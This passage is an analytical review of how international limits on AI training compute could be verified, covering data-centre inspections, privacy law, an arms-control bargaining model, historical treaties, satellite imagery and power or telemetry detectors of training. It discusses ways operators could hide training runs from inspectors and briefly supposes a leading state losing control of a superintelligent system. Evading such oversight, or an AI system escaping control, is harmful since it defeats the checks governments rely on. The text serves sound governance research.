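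Inspectors could do part of their work while a data centre is being built, when the operator would expose its floor plan but no model weights or customer data. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of verifying a facility's design, in this case to check that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

This works much better for inference than for research, because researchers change their code constantly. Even the SL5 draft lets experimental code run without full human review on machines that don't hold the weights. RAND's design is for finished models only, but the training sites that matter most for a cap on FLOP need the flexibility it gives up.

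### Customers who did not agree to an inspection

An inspection of one company's training run can affect unrelated companies in the same data centre. Some tenants rent floor space for their own machines, while others rent time on the operator's chips. Data centre landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, according to an article in Lawfare, and tenants take whatever space they can get because hardly any is vacant. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule whose provisions included hosting model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but according to Lawfare, the government then lost interest in the problem. Separate servers would help an inspector avoid disturbing other tenants, though they would all still share the building and its staff.

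*Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers* (Nichols, Kotlarsky and Blumberg, 2025) discusses the difficult questions an operator may face when police get a warrant to copy servers in a shared data centre, such as whom to notify and how to meet its contractual duty to protect the other tenants' data. Inspections would raise the same questions regularly, even when nobody is suspected of a crime.

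Operators with government customers also risk being sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against companies that knowingly present false claims to the US government for payment. Nichols and colleagues warn that inaccurate statements about privacy and security could lead to such cases. They also mention a data centre company's chief executive, whom prosecutors charged in October 2024 with deceiving a federal agency about the company's security and reliability rating. An operator that promised an agency exclusive access to its servers, then let inspectors in without telling the agency, might be in legal trouble too.

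New contracts that mention inspections could solve much of this. But they would not settle who pays if an inspector leaks a customer's files, since the customer would probably sue the operator long before it could sue an international body. Operators will probably fight over such terms, much as the biotechnology industry resisted inspections of its plants.

### What American law protects

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, asks what the US government could make cloud companies reveal about their customers without violating the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and the First Amendment protects free speech, including the right not to speak. Lu's conclusions vary with the kind of information:

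| Information | Examples | The customer's privacy | The operator's free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and payment records | Name, IP address, payment details, compute used, length of a run | Probably not protected | The government can probably require disclosure |
| The operator's opinion of a model | Whether the model could help with cyberattacks | Depends on what the operator must open to form an opinion | Courts may scrutinise the requirement more strictly |
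| Encrypted content | Training data, models, stored files | Probably protected | The government probably cannot make the operator write decryption tools |

A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 shows how reporting requirements could lead cloud companies to look at customers' data. It would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, along with the customers' names, addresses and payment details. The companies already had most of this information. But they couldn't tell what a model can do from a bill for 10,000 chips, so they might have had to look at the customer's data or guess. The executive order behind much of the proposal was revoked in January 2025.

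For usage records, Lu relies on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the phone numbers people dial, because callers give them to the phone company. She expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way. But encrypted content is closer to a locked briefcase, and courts have also become more protective of digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court reasoned that people do not really volunteer their location to a phone company just by carrying a phone.

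The law is still unsettled on whether encryption creates a right to privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that it does not, because encrypted text is like text in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu cites the reply that people can learn a language but cannot work out a good encryption key.

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that searches files for its own reasons. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required Google to report such images but not to search for them. Cloud companies are not known to examine the models their customers train. Lu thinks courts might well treat them as agents of the government if a law required them to start.

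Companies could ask customers to agree to searches in their terms of service, but courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent. The terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice that the companies monitor content for the police.

Lu's free speech argument is weaker. Courts usually allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not too burdensome, so a requirement to report compute use would probably be upheld. She argues that an order to write decryption tools would force a company to express a view of privacy that it rejects. Some courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. One of the best-known rulings was later withdrawn. In 2016 Apple resisted an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone,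 but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

The three big cloud companies let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing. An operator may therefore have no readable data to give an inspector, who would then have to ask the customer.

The register of jobs used in compute accounting consists mostly of records that Lu thinks the government can demand. Checking the register is harder, because reading a customer's code or rerunning its work means opening content that the Fourth Amendment probably protects. An American agency could therefore obtain the register more easily than it could verify it.

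She recommends limiting by law which information the government can request and which companies the rules cover, and sticking to objective measures such as the compute used. She also recommends using chips that measure and report their own work, or other technology that shows a regulator little more than whether the customer complied. But she admits that regulators may find the information less useful if they receive less of it.

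In addition to the Constitution's protections, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts when service providers may disclose their customers' communications and records. Congress could amend the Act to allow inspections, but it could not remove a constitutional right by passing a law.

### Foreign inspectors and personal data

Some laws depend on the nationality of the person who sees the data. A US Justice Department programme that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts certain transactions that give people in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive personal data or to government-related data. Nichols and colleagues list the programme among the legal risks for data centres.

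A Chinese inspector who could read customers' files might cause a problem under this programme, though one who only counted chips probably would not. The programme covers defined classes of transactions, which may not include inspections, but operators would be unwise to assume that its exemptions protect them. If the US government agreed to inspections in a treaty, it could settle the question in the law that carried the treaty out. An operator that hosted a trial inspection before any treaty existed would be less certain of its legal position.

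The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can also apply to data centres outside the EU, and one of its main requirements is adequate protection when personal data moves to another country. Totals of chip-hours should raise few difficulties, but logs that identify users could. An operator would probably struggle to promise adequate protection under MIRI's draft treaty, because the inspecting body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments.

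Some customers' data may already be within the legal reach of foreign governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. The data ends in 2024 and is patchy, with no identified operator for 36% of the investment. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. A hospital whose records sit in an American-run data centre in its own country may therefore already be exposed to American legal demands. Still, a demand for particular records is narrower than a standing right to inspect every customer's data.

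### From large training runs to ordinary computing

A wider civil liberties worry is that governments could use powers created for a few huge training runs to watch ordinary computing. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at MIRI, Gloria Z (2026) argues that one of the worst ways AI governance could fail is by sacrificing personal privacy in its name. Fist and colleagues, who want the government to fund verification technology, also warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, such as by concentrating power in a few companies.

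The Commerce Department's proposal shows how this could happen. It concerned large models, but its examples of malicious activity ranged from attacks that overload websites to the generation of misinformation, and it let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models were potentially dangerous. A government with a broad view of misinformation could have applied those provisions widely. A decryption tool would be worse, because it would work on every customer's files regardless of why it was built.

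An agreement's scope can also grow without any bad faith, because better algorithms would force it to cover smaller groups of chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 5,000 chips would have to drop to about 60 after four years, which would bring in many more companies and universities.

The usual reply is that inspectors need to check only users of thousands of chips over several months, as in Baker and colleagues' scheme. This is a good answer for a developer that trains on its own chips in its own building, because there are few such developers and no small customers share the building. It works less well in a shared cloud, where inspectors have to know that the small customers really are small.

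Suppose a cloud site has 100,000 chips, and 1,000 small customers rent 40 chips each, or 40% of the site. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 3.2% of the site's computing time over 90 days. If inspectors ignored all the small customers, the operator could hide 12 forbidden runs of that size among them. It would need to invent only 80 customers to hide one.

Inspectors could look for invented customers without reading anyone's files. If they picked 40 of the 1,000 customers at random and checked that each was a genuine, independent business, they would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 80 invented ones. But they would need the full customer list, and 40 companies would have to answer questions without being under any suspicion. Real companies that secretly worked for the operator might pass the check. The threshold can spare small customers from having their data examined, but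 the operator still has to list them on the register.

If the connections between groups of chips were slow, as Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would not need to know who the small customers are. But at the speed limit in their example, a customer would need about three months to upload a terabyte. A higher limit might be enough for some customers, but it would also make forbidden training easier.

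The threshold also doesn't protect people who use AI without renting chips. A chatbot may run on tens of thousands of chips, far above any proposed threshold, even though each of its millions of users needs only a tiny part of them. Their conversations would pass through the machines that inspectors want to check.

Inspectors do not necessarily need to see those conversations. Gloria Z suggests checking the process instead, for example by requiring every request to pass through approved software with safety filters and audit logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a way to process encrypted requests so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read them. It hopes this will protect both its model weights and its users' data. Gloria Z sees a commercial reason to expect more of this, since companies already sell privacy and could use much of the same technology for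 verification. But she thinks the biggest remaining problem is auditing the hardware, and a user is even less able than an inspector to check whether a chip works as claimed.

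## Why states fear inspectors

A company that lets inspectors in might lose its secrets to a competitor. A government also has to worry that they could learn something that helps an enemy defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think states refuse to give rivals enough access to verify an arms agreement because the same access may show the rivals how to attack them. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. In principle, two rivals could save what they would spend on an arms race by agreeing on the settlement it would have led to. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat. But a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving the other side enough access to its territory,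 so fear of cheating doesn't explain why states refuse that access.

### How much detection a deal needs

Their model has two states. State B might arm, and state A might monitor it. They bargain over a set of disputed issues, and each period goes as follows:

1. A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of what is in dispute.
2. B decides whether to admit monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
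3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming in secret, which may succeed or fail.
4. If B succeeds, A finds out immediately, but too late to prevent it. If B fails, A may or may not detect the attempt.

"Conflict" covers any costly response, including war, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup, and an arms race. The table gives the symbols, slightly simplified, with invented example values.

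| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that failed | To be found |
| S | What both states together gain from a deal, compared with having none | 2 |
| G | What B gains if it succeeds in arming, compared with having no deal | 6 |

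S and G are totals over all future periods, measured in units of the value of the disputed issues in one period. With δ at 0.95, everything in dispute is worth 20 of these units.

Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. In a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as A sees no sign of arming. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 holds that a deal without inspectors is possible exactly when:

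δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what B can expect to gain from one attempt to cheat. The left side is the largest punishment B can expect. A can offer B at most S for complying, because A would be better off without a deal if it offered more. B loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A catches the attempt.

In the example, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 = 0.47 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so A has to detect a failed attempt with a probability of at least about 0.16.

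B needs ten attempts on average to succeed. If it kept trying, A would have about a 60% chance of catching it before it succeeded.

The result depends heavily on the other values. If the chance of success doubles to 0.2, the necessary detection probability rises to about 0.43. If the gain from arming is 9 instead of 6, it rises to about 0.33. But if the deal is worth 4 instead of 2, a detection probability of about 0.03 is enough, because B has more to lose. Nobody can measure these quantities for real states, so the formula can only show what makes a deal easier or harder.

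### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

If A's spies and satellites cannot detect enough, B could admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the example, if A detected every attempt to arm, B would comply even if successful arming were worth everything in dispute.

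Now suppose the inspectors also learn where B's defences are weak. Conflict becomes more attractive to A, by an amount we can call X. The deal has to give A at least X more than it would get without a deal, or A will use what it has learned and attack. It also has to give B enough that B does not expel the inspectors and try to arm. Both amounts have to come out of the surplus:

X + λG − k/δ ≤ S

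This rearranges the condition that Proposition 3 adds for deals with inspectors. In the example, B needs about 0.5 of the surplus of 2, leaving about 1.5 for A. If the inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than 1.5, no offer can satisfy both states.

It also becomes harder for inspectors to detect enough cheating, because B would be weaker in a conflict while it is open to inspection, so new weapons would be worth more to it. The table below assumes that A has a 5% chance of detecting an attempt without inspectors, that A's advantage in a conflict grows steadily as inspections detect more, and that B loses whatever A gains.

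| A's advantage from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.3 | 19% | 55% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 22% | 30% | Yes, in a narrow range |
| 1.0 | 31% | 20% | No |

In the last row, any inspection intrusive enough to deter B is also too dangerous for B to accept, so negotiating over the number of visits would not help. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even when it is not breaking any rule.

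In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, which is closer to the situation between the United States and China. In this version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that had complied could be punished for cheating. This matters for AI because a detector like Kimpson's would produce many false alarms across a large site.

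The model also omits restrictions on civilian activity that make cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman give the example of banning all motor vehicles so that nobody has to tell military ones from civilian ones. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow connections between groups of chips is another such restriction.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM had to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. For years Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. Much of this became known only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

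The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Iraq planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It is hard to see why Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors if it had so little left to hide.

Coe and Vaynman take most of their answer from a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. The United States was covertly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters and opposition groups. The evidence for the infiltration is firmer than the evidence for what the CIA did with it. The uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts of those years all failed, so the inspections did not bring the regime down.

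Iraq's behaviour fits this explanation well. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and inspectors would have seen how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings are unusually good evidence because the speakers were not trying to persuade foreigners.

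American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for the popular postwar explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, and plenty of evidence against it.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. This is much less certain. As evidence that inspections could have been thorough enough, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which settled the question at modest cost, but the group did so under American occupation. A government already trying to overthrow Saddam also might not have accepted a favourable report from inspectors.

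The case also shows that an intelligence agency can infiltrate a neutral inspectorate, as the CIA did with UNSCOM, a United Nations body.

### Warships, but not armies or aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections, but failed to agree on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman think warships were easier to limit because states could see for themselves what their rivals were building. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report any serious violation in time for rivals to react.

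Soldiers and aircraft were much harder to count because civilians could quickly become soldiers and civilian factories could switch to making bombers. British officials noted that France could draft civilian mechanics into its air force. A limit on peacetime forces would therefore have meant little unless inspectors could also watch civilian industry. The Allies had done this in defeated Germany, and both Britain and France thought it had worked.

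But Britain would not accept the same inspections at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors saw how weak Britain was. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

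Coe and Vaynman read conference records and internal discussions and found little support for some historians' suggestion that the powers simply preferred to limit offensive weapons. Governments discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised early that inspections could expose their secrets. The CIA concluded in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also reveal more American secrets. It judged that the Soviets would gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, where their own intelligence was limited, but that the United States would gain more overall because Soviet society was so closed.

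Better satellites removed some of the need for inspections. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile and bomber numbers. The American proposal required inspections that the Soviets rejected, and American officials privately did not want them either. By 1972, when the two countries signed the SALT I arms limitation agreement, satellites could reliably count missile launchers, though not the missiles themselves. The agreement therefore limited silos and submarines, and needed no inspectors.

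Satellites could not solve the problem for the smaller missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials later realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into their own most sensitive factories, and the CIA recommended against on-site inspections. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive inspections but kept them away from important secrets, partly by using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

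The Soviet government also changed its mind about how much inspections would harm it. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power much. By April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive inspections than the United States wanted, although some of these offers were probably bluffs.

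### Could domestic politics explain it instead?

Earlier arms control scholars also knew that governments worried about espionage, but many thought domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. In the United States, opponents of a treaty could always argue that its inspections were too weak.

Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagree about how tempted the other side is to cheat and how likely it is to get away with it. If inspections revealed nothing dangerous, a government could adopt inspections thorough enough to satisfy its most suspicious hawks. Domestic disagreement therefore prevents a deal only because inspections that thorough would reveal too much for the other side to accept.

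This reply works only if the hawks sincerely want better inspections, since people who want no agreement at all can keep asking for more. Coe and Vaynman's own research gives reason to doubt such sincerity. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. A record of demands and refusals is therefore weak evidence of what either government feared.

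The Soviet change of mind also fits both explanations. The trade-off became milder largely because Gorbachev and his allies took a different view from the generals, who had their own reasons for keeping outsiders away. Because politics decided how severe the trade-off seemed, it is hard to explain the treaty by the trade-off alone. An American paper from 1963 noted that the Soviet leadership also objected on principle to any authority on its territory that it did not control. Better sensors would do little to overcome that objection.

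Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that the trade-off caused that spending. They also chose the cases themselves and judged how severe each trade-off was from what officials said about it. Still, the private records from Britain, Iraq and the CIA make it hard to dismiss the fear of inspectors as an excuse. There is good evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but weaker evidence that it is usually the main reason states don't reach one.

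### What a count of AI chips would tell a rival

A complete register of a country's AI chips would be very useful to inspectors, but it would also help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that see chips as crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. Even in peacetime, a list of locations could help someone planning a cyberattack.

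Revealing a data centre's location matters little for the largest commercial sites, which satellites can already find, but more for small military clusters that a rival might not otherwise know about. Harack and colleagues suggest that special hardware could allow close monitoring of chips while making it impossible to locate them accurately. A state that used such hardware to hide its chips could not also let inspectors count them in person or let the chips report their positions.

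The total number of chips may be sensitive even if nobody knows where they are. Commercial chips, like the French mechanics who worried British officials, are a reserve that a government could draw on in a crisis. A register would show a rival how large this reserve is. If it also recorded what the chips were being used for, the rival could estimate how many the government could take without stopping essential services. A country with fewer chips than its allies believed would be in a similar position to Britain in 1932. Harack and colleagues also point out that an inspection can expose a state that is bluffing about its strength.

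The most sensitive information is probably about military workloads. An inspector who saw only the size and timing of jobs might infer that an intelligence agency had suddenly become busy, or that a new system was about to enter service. An inspector who saw the contents could learn what the agency was looking for. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might have to cover even these uses. They think few verification methods would be acceptable under those conditions. They expect only limited progress on verification for AI-enabled weapons, even with five years of serious effort.

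Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for a nuclear bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Their comparison helps show which AI rules would be easiest to accept. Plants that produce the material are large, few and slow, while turning it into a weapon is quick and could be hidden at many military bases. A ban on production therefore needs less intrusive inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this pattern, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

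A very large training run is more like producing the material, because it needs a huge site and takes months. As algorithms improve and the same run fits into smaller clusters, training becomes more like building the weapon. In the model, λ goes up and τ goes down, so inspectors have to see more just as the places they need to enter become more sensitive.

### When openness costs little

Harack and colleagues describe two conditions under which the trade-off is mild or disappears. One is that the check reveals only what the agreement requires. If a device could prove that a site had not exceeded its limit and reveal nothing else, the rival would learn nothing it could exploit. Past inspections usually revealed much more, which is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.

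The other condition is that the rival's intelligence services already know whatever the inspectors would see. Hiding the location of a data centre that already appears in satellite images would be pointless, for example. But this condition is harder to rely on, because a government seldom knows exactly what its rival has found out. An inspection might also confirm what the rival had only guessed, which could help someone planning an attack.

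*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is optimistic about one kind of agreement, a ban on projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It uses a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that inspections work best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition well. But a project to build superintelligence, the paper argues, would stand out from most civilian AI work, and nobody would depend on its product yet. States could also keep the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

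Katzke and Futerman's claim that the project would be easy to distinguish seems too optimistic. Inspectors would have to tell it apart from a company training its next commercial model, which could use the same chips and buildings. They concede that this would be harder if developers could split training between sites or needed much less compute.

Their stronger argument is that if a race would be disastrous for everyone, a treaty is worth a great deal, and states should accept more exposure to get it. The model supports this, since doubling the surplus in the example from 2 to 4 raises the advantage that inspections can safely give A from about 1.5 to about 3.5. But the argument only works if governments agree that the race would be disastrous.

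### What a leader would give up

A country that expects to win the race may not agree to a deal. Coe and Vaynman point out that even people who believe in military superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, so a leader could in principle accept a deal in return for large concessions. This could be unusually difficult with AI, because if the leader expected its advantage to last for decades, the weaker country would have to offer something worth as much for as long. The weaker country might also catch up during the agreement and then withdraw its concessions.

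A lasting lead would make cheating more tempting too, as in the example where G rises from 6 to 9 and the necessary detection probability doubles from 0.16 to 0.33. The leader would also have more to lose from the inspections themselves, because its training methods are what the other side most needs to catch up.

The history of arms control is not encouraging. Harack and colleagues consider a pessimistic reading in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. In their more balanced reading, dramatic new technologies have sometimes made governments seriously discuss controls that would otherwise have been unthinkable.

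Katzke and Futerman reply that the leader is wrong about what it would win. A rival that feared permanent defeat might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The leader might also lose control of the system, and even if it didn't, the few people in charge could use it to take power at home. They illustrate this with a simple game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect.

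This argument depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government confident of controlling the system and keeping its lead might value racing alone at more than 10, and would then have a reason to race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Better inspections could show such a government that its rival was complying, but would not give it a reason to comply itself.

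## The case for checking from outside, or not at all

If inspectors could expose so much, governments might prefer to sign only agreements they can check without inspectors. They already watch each other's data centres by satellite, study sales records and recruit informants, none of which requires the other side's permission. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would protect some of these methods by having states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and remote sensors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and New START contained similar promises.

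Other critics reject limits on AI altogether. They expect a determined rival to cheat however much inspectors are allowed to see, so they would refuse both the agreement and the inspections.

### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies what ordinary daylight images reveal about very large data centres. Its author, a trained image analyst, examined two sites. For the site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the analyst compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by the builder, Khazna, which planned a 100-megawatt site. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the analyst set out to identify the equipment outside an operating data centre.

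An analyst can recognise a large data centre by the equipment around it. Cooling towers have big round fans on top, backup generators look like rows of narrow boxes, and substations are grey lots full of thin steel frames. A large building surrounded only by trucks is probably a warehouse. To see these features, the analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, which private companies sell.

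At Ajman, the images confirmed one of Khazna's claims and contradicted two others:

| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| Construction had begun by 15 October 2024 | The outline of the site and disturbed ground on 14 October |
| The steel structures were complete by 21 April 2025 | Unfinished foundations on 3 April, and a metal frame that still looked incomplete in August |
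| The site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 | A main building still under construction in late August |

The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April 2025, Khazna had moved the first phase's completion date to December 2026.

The images gave a much less precise measure of capacity. At Colossus, analysts counted the cooling units and used a method from Epoch AI to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate implies 200,000 to 500,000 chips. That is precise enough to show that the site is very large, but not to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the difference of 300,000 chips could complete more than 90 runs of that size in 90 days.

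Images work better when a rule concerns something visible. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. In April 2025, photographs from a hired aeroplane showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting the turbines did not require anyone to enter the site or learn anything about its computers.

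But a photograph of a roof doesn't show which chips are underneath or what they are doing. Even the cooling estimate depends on assumptions, because an image shows how many fans there are but not how fast they turn. An operator could also replace old chips with faster ones without changing the outside of the building. Images taken during construction may reveal where the racks will stand. Heat-sensing satellites might show whether a finished site is running, but they would not show whether its chips were training a model. The company SatVu launched such a satellite in March 2026, which can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

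The federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing where to look, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. This view is more pessimistic than Clymer's result for sites above 10 megawatts, though intelligence agencies could also use building permits and informants.

### Why workloads are hard to recognise

Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, so a natural next step is to measure the electricity they use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose putting a meter on the site's main power supply. The operator would still have to consent, but nobody would have to enter the rooms where the chips are.

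The method relies on a regular cycle in the power used for training. When many chips train a model together, they use a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The timing of the training cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector continually adjusts to it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill isn't detailed enough.

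In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes and raised false alarms in 1% of the periods without a training run. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings over whole days, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and had to invent their own model of how inference uses power. An operator could also hide some runs by deliberately varying its work, though it would probably have to sacrifice a considerable amount of computing.

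Legitimate work might also set off the detector. Some data centres run inference in large, regular batches, for example to test a model on thousands of questions, which may produce the same kind of beat. Chips' own power controls can also create a regular signal. Even correctly identifying training might not prove a violation, since most proposed agreements allow small training runs and the beat does not show how large a run is. Measuring total energy does not solve this problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that it only weakly limits the amount of hidden computing, because the energy needed for each operation varies so much.

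More detailed measurements help, but they require more access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) classified work as training, inference or other with 97% accuracy, using a probe clamped to the power cables of a single chip.

A cloud company could instead report what its chips' built-in counters record. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared training with 286 unusual but legitimate ways of running inference. One useful measure is how many calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Image recognition, language models reading their prompts, and models using less precise numbers all fell within the range for training. A simple rule based on this measure would therefore wrongly flag honest customers as training models.

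A detector trained on many examples does much better than a simple rule. Gargiulo and Kulp note that readings from the counters can reliably identify undisguised training. But the operator controls the software that supplies these readings and could replace them with a recording of permitted work, so outsiders who rely on them have to trust the company they want to check.

### Reports from cloud companies and suppliers

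A cloud company can see that a customer has rented 10,000 chips for a month without knowing whether they are being used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do, alongside physical audits and tracking of components. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals, of which two include such checks and five include reports on compute use.

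These reports are most useful when the cloud company wants to obey the rule and the customer does not. They can expose a customer that uses its own name, and perhaps a shell company with no plausible need for so many chips. A customer could split its order among several companies, although it would then have to train over slower connections. The reports help little if the cloud company and its government are cheating together, the case that most worries a rival government. The new American controls on remote access only partly avoid this problem, because foreign data centres supply much of the information that exporters need.

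Chip sales records can show how many chips a country has bought, but not where it put them or how it used them. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking at suppliers of the many other specialised components in a data centre. Auditors could also check whether a company's spending figures add up and whether its explanation makes sense. For example, they should question an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

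Scher and Thiergart would also watch for the economic effects of AI. Financial data and scientific publications might show that a country is getting more from its AI than its declared models could provide. They estimate this monitoring would take one to two years to prepare. It would probably detect a violation only after an undeclared model was in use, and Baker and colleagues point out that a state could delay the visible effects by using the model only for its own AI research.

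### People who might talk

Many people have to know about a large training run, or at least about the buildings and chips it needs. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose in their RAND working paper therefore rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Governments have already used all three. Satellite images and workload classification are only supplements in the paper's scheme, because a state could evade them even if they worked well.

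A whistleblower programme would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspecting party. Anyone who knew about a hidden run could then tell that the declaration was false. Employees would also meet representatives of the inspecting party regularly in person, which would make it harder for their own government to silence them. They might be able to report anonymously or receive a reward. A formal programme requires a lot of cooperation from the inspected state, even if no inspector enters a data centre.

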